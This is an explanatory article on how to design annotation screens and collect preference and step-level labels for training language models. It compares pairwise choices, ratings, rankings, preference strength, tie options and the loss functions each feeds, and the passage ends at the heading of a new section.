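# Designing annotation interfaces and data collection for preference and process supervision of language models

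## What changes when annotators judge model outputs instead of assigning classes?

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust how the model behaves so that it follows instructions and gives answers people find useful. Part of post-training uses human judgements of the model's output. Annotators read what the model wrote and record which of two answers is better, which sentence is false, or where a calculation first goes wrong. The best-known procedure of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

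Annotators judge model outputs to produce training data. In preference supervision, they compare or score whole responses, each of which is one complete output to a prompt. In process supervision, they judge the intermediate steps by which a model reached its result. The screens, guidelines and quality checks for both come from older work in which annotators sort items into classes, and much of this is poorly suited to judging outputs.

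### Labelling with a gold answer

To collect data for a spam filter, researchers have several annotators label each email from a fixed set of options, spam or not spam, with written guidelines for borderline cases. The majority label goes into the dataset, and researchers treat it as the correct or "gold" answer. They also use gold answers to check the annotators. Researchers usually label a small sample carefully, mix it into everyone's queue, and score each annotator on agreement with the gold labels and with colleagues, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic.

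Raw agreement is a flattering measure when one class dominates. Two annotators who each call 80% of emails "not spam" will agree on 68% of them by luck alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 90% of emails, κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators. Weighted kappa suits ordered scales because it penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

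Discarding items on which annotators disagree still works for language models when the question is narrow enough. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark for models that remember their users' preferences, asked three annotators to judge, yes or no, whether applying a stored preference would suit a given task, and kept only the items on which all three agreed. This removed unusual formatting styles, which some annotators found readable and others thought wrong for formal writing. That is sensible for a benchmark, but someone training a general assistant can't drop such cases so easily, because users will ask for formal writing and the model has to format it somehow.

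### What breaks when the item is a fresh response

Most open-ended requests have no gold answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements behind two datasets of preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt with one marked as preferred. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair, and in 39% of pairs they favoured opposite responses, not counting pairs where every annotator saw a tie or a slight difference. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response separately from 1 to 5. Their ratings favoured opposite responses in 24% of pairs, and weighted kappa was 0.389.

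The researchers then read samples of the split pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. Verbosity contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the sampled pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and prompts that allowed more than one reading contributed in about a fifth. Outright errors in a response contributed in 14% and 24%, respectively. So some of the disagreement arose because one person spotted a mistake that another missed, but most came from people wanting different things.

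The pairwise format doesn't cause the low agreement. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared pairs of solution paths on a question with a decidable answer. They could choose either path, "both good" or "both bad". All three gave the same label on 70 of 100 items, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.71. This is a different statistic from the weighted kappa above, and the sample is small, but the gap between the two values is wide.

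Annotators also have far more to read. According to *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an annotator comparing two long responses has to understand the conversation, read both responses in full, match the corresponding passages, go back and forth between them, and then reduce all the differences to a single click. Annotators skip parts of this work. Bai and colleagues did not expect their annotators to check many facts, and found that they often preferred responses containing dead web links.

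The judgement also depends on what else is on the screen. Unlike a spam label, which applies to an email on its own, a preference only records that one response was judged better than the other. Both may be wrong, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, and a model can still learn from the pair. The wording of the question matters too. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare clips of a vehicle collecting coins and heading for a goal. One clip could have the higher score while the other showed better driving decisions. Showing people the computed quantities, training them, and rewording the question each shifted their choices towards at least one of the rules being tested, though rewording worked only in some settings. These were sequential tasks, and the effect on chat responses could be smaller.

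Some annotators may have no settled preference to report. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two responses and then justify the choice on a new page. On four trials per person, that page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and some wrote confident reasons for a choice they had not made. The second page had no A/B label and no copy of the other response, so this was partly a memory test. People might catch more swaps with both texts in view. Still, a written reason is weaker evidence of a firm preference than it appears to be.

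In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) connect results like these to decades of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on. They would trust a label more if the same annotator gives it again weeks later, gives it under a different wording, and acts on it when faced with a real choice. In two existing datasets, they found that removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But where one response is clearly better, they think the preference is probably real.

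### How a judgement becomes a training signal

A classifier learns to reproduce the annotators' labels, but in post-training the labels go through further steps before they affect the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on good example answers. They then collect comparisons of its responses and use them to train a reward model, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score for the response. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that score highly.

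The link between a click and a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The reward model then predicts that an annotator will pick A about 73% of the time, because the scores differ by 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B. Picking B lowers A's score and raises B's, in a much larger update than picking A would cause.

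The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 73%, so a reward model trained on pairs alone has no fixed point for "good enough". The 73% might mean that 27 people in 100 really prefer B, that one annotator wavers, or that some clicks were careless, and the formula does not distinguish between these cases. It can still predict choices well. Bai and colleagues compared their reward models' score gaps with annotators' choices on held-out pairs and found a close match for helpfulness data, though the models were slightly under-confident once data on harmful requests was mixed in.

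Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but computes the score from the language model itself. A response scores high if the model gives it a higher probability than a frozen earlier copy does. Training on a preference pair therefore raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. DPO uses the same pairs, so the annotator's task doesn't change.

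Either way, the label becomes a target, and training reinforces whatever raises the language model's score, even when that score reflects annotator habits that nobody meant to reward. To limit this, developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Majority voting adds another problem because it records pairs that split the annotators the same way as pairs they agreed on. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on majority labels from MultiPref. Its average confidence in its preferred response was 79% on pairs where annotators agreed and still 66% on pairs that most of them had called a tie. On pairs with opposed preferences, its confidence was about as high as on agreed ones.

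Teams also can't always tell from a reward model's scores that its training labels were bad. Wu trained reward models on data with some of the labels swapped and used them for best-of-N selection, sampling N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Wu then graded the selected responses with a reward model trained on the intact labels. With half the labels swapped, selection was no better than taking a response at random, as expected, because a 50% swap leaves no information. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as N grew, so a team watching only those scores would have seen steady progress.

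### A right answer from wrong reasoning

Whole-response judgements have a blind spot that a small sum brings out. The problem is: a rectangle measures 3 by 6; what is its area? A model writes:

1. 3 + 6 = 9.
2. 2 × 9 = 18.
3. So the area is 18.

The model's answer of 18 is correct, because 3 × 6 = 18, but the model calculated the perimeter, which happens to equal the area for this rectangle. For a 4 by 5 rectangle, the same method would give 18, but the area is 20.

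Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, so here it rewards the solution in full. A reward model trained on such feedback is an outcome reward model (ORM). Process supervision gives feedback on each step. An annotator labels every line, for example as positive, neutral or negative, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from these labels to score steps. In this solution, line 3 is negative. Lines 1 and 2 are harder to label. Both are true and neither helps, so "neutral" seems right, but another annotator could fairly mark line 1 as the mistake because the wrong method starts there. Step labels catch errors that outcome labels miss, but annotators can disagree about where an error begins.

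### An early preference screen

Bai and colleagues published screenshots of the chat interface that Anthropic used in 2022 to collect training data from crowdworkers. Many later annotation interfaces resemble it.

| Part of the screen | What the annotator does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Reads a pop-up at the start and can return to it later | Nothing |
| Message box | Writes a request, then follow-ups | The prompt and the conversation so far |
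| Responses A and B | Reads two candidate replies, from one model or from two | The two members of the preference pair |
| Row of choice buttons | Picks a side and how strongly | The preferred response and the preference strength |
| Notes and overall rating | Comments on the conversation or rates it | Optional extra information |
| Edit option (a later addition, for some annotators) | Rewrites one of the responses | A new pair, with the edit assumed better than the original |

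The conversation continues from the response the annotator chose, so each turn adds a comparison and a typical conversation yields about four. In a second version of the screen, annotators were asked to provoke the model and pick the more harmful response. Those conversations got worse turn by turn, and Bai and colleagues came to think this had made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have annotators pick the better response in these conversations too.

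Lambert describes the row of buttons as an eight-point scale. The even number of points leaves no option for a tie, and the instructions told annotators to click near the middle when two responses were about equally good or bad. The researchers then discarded comparisons at the weakest strength, so the buttons nearest the middle effectively served as a tie option. They treated all other comparisons as binary choices of equal weight, so "much better" and "somewhat better" had the same effect on training.

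The gold-label routine did not work in this setup because every conversation was different, annotators who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because their pairs were harder to call, and the team replaced the models roughly every week in the last phase. The researchers instead spot-checked how well people wrote, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They later measured about 63% agreement between themselves and the crowdworkers. Choosing at random between two options would give 50%, so this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.26. Wu's participants, judging pairs from the same dataset four years later, matched its labels 56.1% of the time.

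### Decisions behind any labelling screen

Anthropic's team had to settle a handful of questions that anyone building such a tool will face:

- What unit does the annotator judge? It can be a whole response, a stretch of text, one step, or the entire run of an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task through software tools. The annotation tool Potato has different controls for each, such as radio buttons for a whole run and text highlighting for a factual error.
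- What scale do the answers use? Options include a plain choice, a choice with preference strength, a rating of each response, and a ranking of several, as on the screen for OpenAI's InstructGPT. Designers can also combine them. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collects a pairwise choice, yes/no labels on whether each response leaks sensitive information or omits something the task needs, and written reasons.
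- How much context does the screen show? An annotator who wrote the prompt knows what it meant, but may also reward flattery. Lambert lists it as an open question whether the same person should do both jobs, and notes that separating them makes live multi-turn conversations impractical.
- What help does the annotator get? The human guidelines for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build large preference datasets, covered web search and the use of language models, neither of which played a part in Anthropic's screen.
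- Who judges? *Whose Gold?* (2026) tests whether a different pool of annotators would change the answer, and reports large disagreement between pools on individual items, which small leaderboards can hide.
- Which items come up? Lambert's advice is to collect judgements on responses from the model in training or a close relative, because models differ in their habits. Bai and colleagues did this with their weekly updates. For part of the data they also had a reward model preselect the responses, most often from 16 samples, so annotators saw better candidates.

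### What open-source tools offer

Annotation tools now include ready-made screens for pairwise comparison. Label Studio's *Human Preferences collection for RLHF* template shows a prompt above two answer boxes, and the annotator clicks one. Label Studio recommends two responses per prompt to keep the task simple, and its *LLM Ranker* handles longer lists. distilabel's *Preference* collects ratings instead, with a 1-to-5 question for each response in Argilla, another annotation tool. Potato's *Pairwise Comparison Annotation* is more configurable. It offers clickable tiles or a slider for strength of preference, and it can show several questions on one screen so that annotators judge fluency and relevance separately. Its tie button is off by default.

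Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)* provides a dedicated screen for labelling steps. In the default mode, the annotator clicks the first incorrect step, and the software marks all earlier steps correct and that step and all later ones incorrect. In the other mode, the annotator judges each step separately, with an optional neutral label in the style of PRM800K, a 2023 dataset of step-labelled solutions. On the rectangle problem, an annotator who puts the mistake at line 3 would produce correct, correct, incorrect in the default mode, but could produce neutral, neutral, incorrect in the other. When the neutral option is on, a zero in the export file means a deliberate neutral judgement, and skipped steps are left blank. When it is off, skipped steps are stored as zero, so a team that merges files from both settings will train on skipped steps as if someone had judged them neutral.

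## Should annotators compare, rate or rank responses?

Suppose a user asks what can replace eggs in pancakes, and a language model writes four responses. Response A suggests mashed banana and gives the right amount. B gives the same advice at three times the length. C says many things work but names none. D recommends extra salt. An annotator could compare these two at a time, rate each one, rank all four, or pick the best, but each of these formats leaves out some information.

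| Format | What an annotator might record | What goes unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | A beats B | How much better A is, whether either is any good, anything about C and D |
| Pairwise choice with preference strength | A is slightly better than B | Whether either is any good |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | A 5, B 5, C 2, D 1 | Any difference between A and B |
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | The size of the gaps, whether even A is good enough |
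| Best of several | A | The order of B, C and D |

Which loss matters depends on how the team will use the labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset paper from Nvidia, recommends reward models trained on ratings for filtering example answers. Their scores stay close to the scale the annotators used, so a team can discard answers that score below "mostly helpful". Scores from models trained on choices are not tied to a rating scale in this way. The best choice-trained model in the paper produced scores between −33.5 and 2.65 on a public test set, and a response scoring −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

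Ratings also have a weakness, because each annotator has to decide what a 3 means and stick to it over hundreds of items. A lenient annotator's 3 may be a harsh one's 2, though both can still choose the same response when comparing two. Survey researchers faced this problem long before language models. As Wang and colleagues recount, Alwin and Krosnick found in 1985 that rating and ranking gave similar overall results but captured different aspects of people's preferences, and McCarty and Shrum found in 2000 that forced-choice ranking distinguished more finely between those preferences.

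### How much a full ranking adds

Ranking produces several preference pairs from a single task. An annotator who orders four responses produces six pairs (4 × 3 / 2), and one who orders nine produces 36.

These pairs overlap heavily, though. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so the third pair adds no information. There are 24 ways to order four responses, so an ordering carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question. Six independent choices could carry 6 bits. The gap is larger with nine responses, which give 36 pairs but at most about 18.5 bits. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. With four responses, an annotator who misreads D and puts it first when it belongs last gets three of the six pairs wrong.

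OpenAI's InstructGPT team (2022) had annotators rank between four and nine responses per prompt. When the team shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because the same responses kept appearing in closely related comparisons. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training update and averaging their losses, so a prompt with nine responses (36 pairs) counted as much as one with four (six pairs). This also saved computation, because the model had to process each response only once per update.

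The annotator's effort also grows with the number of responses. Ordering four responses takes at least five pairwise decisions in the worst case, and ordering nine takes at least 19. With nine, the annotator has to remember all the responses or reread them. Ranking still requires less reading than showing the same pairs separately, because an annotator making six separate comparisons of four responses would see each response three times.

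### Picking the best of several

A team can ask annotators for only the best response instead of a full ranking. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses what a reward model learns from these labels. The language model writes N responses to a prompt and a judge picks the best, which is ordinary pairwise choice when N = 2. The team then pairs the winner with a rejected response, either a random one from the rest or the worst of the set. Finding the worst may take a second judgement.

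The mathematics is cleanest in a simplified version where the rejected response is a fresh sample from the language model. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry score of a response is then

score = log (probability that it wins a set of N / probability that the model writes it) + a constant

Suppose the model writes A, B, C and D equally often, and the judge always prefers them in that order. A wins unless all N samples miss it, which gives it a 44% chance of winning with N = 2 and 68% with N = 4. Working out the others in the same way gives these scores, with the constant set to zero:

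| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 2 | 0.56 | 0.22 | −0.29 | −1.39 |
| N = 4 | 1.01 | 0.02 | −1.45 | −4.16 |

Both rows rank the responses correctly, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that this holds in general for this version. The gaps between scores, however, depend on N. The gap between A and B nearly triples, from 0.34 to 0.99, although neither response has changed. Wide gaps help when there are few labels, because a reward model can estimate each score poorly and still rank the responses correctly.

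The drawback is that some comparisons become rare. One training pair in 12 compares C with D at N = 2, but only one in 48 does at N = 4, because C and D hardly ever win a set. A reward model trained on such data has few examples from which to learn the difference between a vague answer and a wrong one.

In Pukdee and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, larger sets worked better when there were few training pairs, but sets of two (N = 2) matched or beat them from 8,192 pairs onwards. At 131,072 pairs, N = 2 led N = 8 by 10 percentage points. The pattern was weaker on real prompts, where larger sets never fell behind, and 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. They conclude that teams should use large sets when short of labels and small sets when short of computing power.

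That advice needs correcting for human annotators. Finding the best of 16 responses by knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one response. The paper puts the number of comparisons at about log₂ N, which would be four, but that is the number of rounds. Over 2,048 prompts, the tournaments would require 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the larger dataset of ordinary pairs, and annotators would read twice as many responses. The real-data labels also came from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which isn't subject to fatigue or inconsistency as people are. People would find the task harder as N grew, because the two best responses in a large set tend to be close in quality. Large sets may still be useful for images, which people can scan quickly, or when an automatic scorer narrows the set first.

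The analysis also matters for choosing which responses to show annotators, because the learned gap between two responses grows with the share of the model's output that falls between them in quality. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by changing how often responses of different quality appeared in the sets. On safety data, accuracy rose with more low-scoring responses and clearly fell with more high-scoring ones. Extra high-scoring responses also hurt accuracy on school mathematics problems, where the useful distinction was between a plausible wrong solution and a correct one. A team that shows annotators only polished responses may therefore train a reward model that is poor at spotting bad ones.

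### Do ratings and choices give the same answer?

A team can turn ratings into choices by comparing the numbers, so that a 5 beats a 4. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether these choices match the ones annotators make directly. Annotators rated responses on a scale of 1 to 7 and separately chose between pairs of them, with "equal" as an option. The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small model released that year.

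Over 500 pairs, the paper's text puts the disagreement between the two formats at 58% for people. Its table gives 59.4%, and the text seems to have swapped the human figure with the one for GPT-3.5, which did the same tasks. The table also shows what the disagreement consisted of:

| Result for the pair | Share of the 500 human comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both formats agreed, including on ties | 40.6% |
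| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the mismatch between the two formats involves ties. Ratings produced a tie in 40.8% of pairs, against 30.9% for direct choices. About 80% of the responses scored above 4 and many got a perfect 7, so two responses often received the same score. Reversals were much rarer, but they still matter. Both formats produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and in about a third of those (14.2% of all pairs) they favored opposite responses.

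The change of format may not have caused all of this disagreement. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well a fourth annotator's choices matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between ratings and choices is 63.1% (40.6 + 45.0 / 2). The comparison is rough, because the two figures may combine annotators differently, but it suggests that switching the format changed the answers about as much as switching the annotator did.

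The paper's explanation for why people reversed their preferences is also shaky. According to its abstract, annotators rated dense responses higher but favoured accuracy when choosing. In an example from the main text, however, the people choosing preferred the denser response and the people rating marked it down. A safer finding is that the two responses were closer in quality in pairs where ratings and choices disagreed.

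Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, using labels from GPT-3.5 because they had too few from humans. They used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. Annotators compared the selected responses with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Alpaca won 33.9% of these comparisons on its own, 39.2% with the ratings-trained reward model and 45.1% with the choice-trained one. When annotators rated the responses instead, the ratings-trained model improved on plain Alpaca by 5.0 points and the choice-trained model by 4.3.

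Only the choice-based evaluation clearly favoured models trained on its own format, although the paper presents this as true of both formats. Responses selected by the choice-trained model led by about 6 points when people chose between responses and trailed by 0.7 when people rated them, a difference too small to support a conclusion. The choice labels also cost four times as much as the ratings ($600 against $150). Teams comparing reward models should still evaluate in both formats, because using only one could have shown a large advantage or none, depending on the format.

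### Both formats on the same responses

In most public datasets, ratings and choices come from different prompts and people, so a gap between a reward model trained on ratings and one trained on choices could have many causes. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting both formats for HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Three to five annotators judged each pair. They first rated both responses on a five-point scale, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then picked one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained their choice in writing.

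Annotators could not choose a tie. A seventh button, labelled "neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that choosing a winner would be pointless. In one example from the guidelines, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco, and both responses are off by many hours.

Under the guidelines, annotators were to put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They were to choose "slightly better" only for minor differences or matters of taste between responses that were equal in correctness and in following instructions. If one answer was right and the other wrong, the right one was "much better". When everything else was equal, annotators were to prefer the shorter response.

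The choices followed the ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Separate annotation would probably give a lower correlation, because here the same people had just entered their ratings when they chose. Annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that choices capture finer differences than a five-point scale can. That must be part of the explanation, but the annotators had also rated correctness and verbosity, which could differ when helpfulness did not. The tie-break rule also told them all to lean toward the same response whenever one was shorter, so agreement in these pairs may partly reflect the rule.

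Response 2 came out ahead in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. Annotators may have favoured the text they read last, or the stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often. Response 2 also led on helpfulness ratings by a similar margin (39.3% to 33.9%), which fits either explanation. A team can rule out the difference in models by assigning positions at random for each pair, and can then measure any preference for the text read last. If annotators see some pairs in both orders, the team can also see which choices depend on position.

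### How filtering raised agreement

The raw choices had a weighted kappa of 0.489, and the published dataset has 0.878. Wang and colleagues got there in three steps:

1. For each pair, they kept only the three judgements closest to one another. They averaged these and rounded the result.
2. They dropped the pairs where even those three were more than two points apart, about 10% of the total. Together with the first step, this raised kappa to 0.843.
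3. They dropped the pairs whose rounded average was zero, 22% of the samples, which brought kappa to 0.878.

Suppose a pair receives the judgements −2, 1, 1 and 2, where negative numbers favour Response 1. The first step removes the −2, and the rest average 1.33, so the pair enters the dataset as "Response 2 is slightly better". Neither the label nor the final kappa reflects that one annotator thought Response 1 was clearly better. Removing the most distant judgement would raise agreement even if annotators had chosen at random. The 0.878 therefore describes agreement in the filtered data, and 0.489 is the better guide to how reliably one more annotator would judge a new pair.

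The third step produces ties even though the screen doesn't offer them. If three annotators answer −1, −1 and 1, their average is −0.33, which rounds to zero, and the pair is dropped despite two of the three preferring Response 1. The team required every annotator to choose a response, then treated about a fifth of the results as ties.

Filtering left 7,118 pairs and helped the reward model. Putting back the pairs with widely spread judgements lowered its benchmark score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the judgements instead of the closest three lowered it further, to 92.3. However, each benchmark pair has one accepted winner, which favours a model trained on clear cases. The discarded judgements may also include real differences in taste.

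### Putting preference strength into the loss

The standard Bradley-Terry loss, which Anthropic used in 2022, ignores strength. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 (2023) also marked how much better the preferred response was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better or unsure", and Meta used these labels in a modified loss. Wang and colleagues compared that loss with the plain one and a new version of their own. If g is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other, and m is the strength from 1 to 3, the three losses are:

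- plain: −log sigmoid(g)
- margin, from Llama 2: −log sigmoid(g − m)
- scaled: −m × log sigmoid(g)

Suppose annotators rated the preferred response "much better", so m = 3, and the reward model scores it 1 higher than the other response. The plain loss is −log sigmoid(1), or 0.31. The margin loss is −log sigmoid(1 − 3), or 2.13, because the gap in scores is 2 short of the margin. The scaled loss is 3 × 0.31, or 0.94, as if the pair had appeared in the data three times.

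| Gap in scores (g) | Strength (m) | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss always falls as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, so training on a pair moves that pair's scores in the right direction. Wang and colleagues worry that the high margin loss on a correct prediction could push the model away from that prediction, but this can't happen for the pair itself.

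The slope of the loss is more informative because it determines how strongly a pair affects the model during training. At a gap of 1 and a strength of 3, the margin and scaled losses have similar slopes, 0.88 and 0.81. The slopes differ more when the model is very right or very wrong. At a gap of 3 in the correct direction, they are 0.50 for the margin loss and 0.14 for the scaled loss. At a gap of 3 in the wrong direction, they are 1.00 and 2.86. The scaled loss therefore focuses most of the training on serious mistakes, while the margin loss keeps widening gaps that are already large enough to get the order right.

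### What the reward models gained

Wang and colleagues trained every version from the same model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested each on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with two responses, one of which is accepted as better.

| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Choices, plain loss | 91.5 |
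| Choices, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Choices, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices derived from the ratings, scaled loss | 92.9 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then collected choices, scaled loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

The last row adds ExPO, which takes the change in the model's weights between the ratings stage and the choice stage and extends it in the same direction. The score of 94.1 was the highest on the public leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

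Ratings and choices alone did about equally well, if annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen response and the loss used that strength well. A margin loss that included strength did no better than the plain loss. Ratings and choices seem to contain different information, because further training on collected choices raised the ratings-trained model's score from 93.0 to 93.7, while training on choices computed from the old ratings gave 92.9.

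These differences are small. With 2,985 test items, chance could move a score by about half a point, and the researchers chose the best learning rates and training checkpoints by their RewardBench scores, which inflates every score in the table. The two formats also had unequal amounts of data, because the ratings included tied pairs while filtering had removed almost a third of the pairs from the choice data. The table is good evidence that neither format is much better than the other, but weaker evidence for the ranking of the top rows.

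RewardBench has a problem similar to the one Bansal and colleagues ran into. Some of its preference labels come from GPT-4. On those subsets, the best HelpSteer2 model scored 11 to 19 points below a rival whose training data included GPT-4 judgements. On the subsets with human labels, the gap was at most 2.2 points. A reward model can apparently score higher on a benchmark by learning from the same kind of judge that labelled it.

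Collecting real choices mattered more when Wang and colleagues used the pairs to train a language model by DPO. They measured the result with AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard, two benchmarks on which GPT-4 Turbo compares responses. Before this training, the model scored 38.1 on AlpacaEval and 55.7 on Arena Hard. Training on the collected choices raised the AlpacaEval score to 40.4 but lowered the Arena Hard score to 52.8. Training on choices derived from ratings lowered both, to 32.6 and 47.7. Accounting for preference strength made hardly any difference here. The plain, margin and scaled versions of DPO all scored between 40.4 and 41.1 on AlpacaEval, well within its margin of error.

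The written explanations, which averaged about 100 words, did little to improve the reward models. A model trained to write an explanation before choosing the better response scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained only to choose scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues caution that the explanations were free-form and the dataset was small, so more structured comments might work better.

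Some teams now routinely collect both ratings and rankings. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for the search feature of the Chinese social platform RedNote. Experts score responses on separate criteria and rank pairs overall, and the team uses these judgements to calibrate the models that do most of the scoring.

### How reliable is preference strength?

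All this assumes that "much better" means roughly the same thing to everyone. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of app screens produced by language models. Their data can be used to check this assumption, though the results may not carry over fully to text. People chose "better" or "much better" for one of the two screens and could not call a tie. The 600 judgements took each person between 2.5 and 4 hours, or 15 to 24 seconds a pair.

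Agreement on which screen was better was low, with a kappa of 0.248. Agreement on the exact option was 0.114, though this counts "better" and "much better" as a complete disagreement. A statistic that gives partial credit for similar answers was 0.265, about the same as the kappa for which screen was better.

The larger problem is that annotators used the scale very differently. One picked the milder options 6% of the time and another 99.5%. If a team used these labels in the scaled loss, the first annotator's judgements would count for far more than the second's, only because the first tended to choose the ends of the scale. A team could correct for this by rescaling each annotator's strength ratings relative to their own average before training.

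Preference strength does carry some information, however. Strong choices matched the majority 77.7% of the time and mild ones 66.9%. This supports Wang and colleagues' argument for the scaled loss, that slight preferences contain more errors and should count for less. But the scaled loss also counts a misclick at the far end of the scale three times.

### Forced choices, ties and sliders

Wang and colleagues left out the tie button so that annotators would have to choose and would look harder for small differences. A study by Peng and colleagues offers some support for this. They invited annotators to revisit the 106 pairs on which the group had split almost evenly, and 13 of the 20 took part. Asked to explain their earlier choices and change them if they wished, they kept 92.7%. If they had originally chosen at random, one might expect them to change more. But they could see their earlier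 choices, and Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed that people readily defend a choice they never made. Repeating the comparisons some weeks later, with the earlier choices hidden, would be a fairer test.

A tie button lets annotators report that they see no difference between two responses. Without one, they have to follow a tie-break rule or click at random, and the reward model then learns the rule or the noise. Identifying a toss-up afterwards takes several judgements, as it did in HelpSteer2, whereas a single annotator could have marked the tie immediately. An annotator who clicks "equal" may mean that both responses are good, that both are bad, or that they can't tell, so a tie button works better with a separate option for two bad responses.

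Ties are a problem in training because the usual loss doesn't account for them. Bansal and colleagues dropped every tie before training their choice-based reward model, and people had marked 30.9% of the human comparisons as ties. A team could instead count a tie as half a win for each response, which makes the loss lowest when the two scores are equal. This would train the reward model to predict no clear preference for such pairs, which plain majority labels failed to do in the MultiPref experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

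*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) proposes recording the annotator's uncertainty directly. For each response, the annotator sets one slider for support and another for opposition, and the screen shows the remainder as hesitation. Unlike a tie button, this distinguishes an annotator who is unsure (30% support, 20% opposition, 50% hesitation) from one who sees both real strengths and real faults (40% support, 40% opposition, 20% hesitation).

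Du reports agreement of 0.79 with sliders, 0.72 with a five-point scale and 0.67 with a plain choice. But the slider figure comes from a special formula that, as printed, divides the total distance between all pairs of annotators by twice the number of pairs, which halves the average distance. If Du calculated it that way, the ordinary average would give about 0.58, below both of the other formats. Sliders were also faster, at 38 seconds per item against 45 for a plain choice, which is odd because they require four settings instead of one click. Each format was tested on a separate group of only five annotators, so a few quick readers in the slider group could explain the difference. Sliders are a reasonable idea, but these results don't yet justify adopting them.

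For most teams, a forced choice with a "slightly better" option on each side is the more flexible design. The team can later keep the slight preferences, give them less weight, or treat them as ties, as Anthropic in effect did when it discarded its weakest comparisons. A tie recorded at the start can't be turned back into a preference. Annotators still need a way to reject both responses, and the guidelines should say what to do when they see no difference, because the reward model will learn whatever rule they follow.

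## Is it better to mark and edit parts of a response than to judge the whole?

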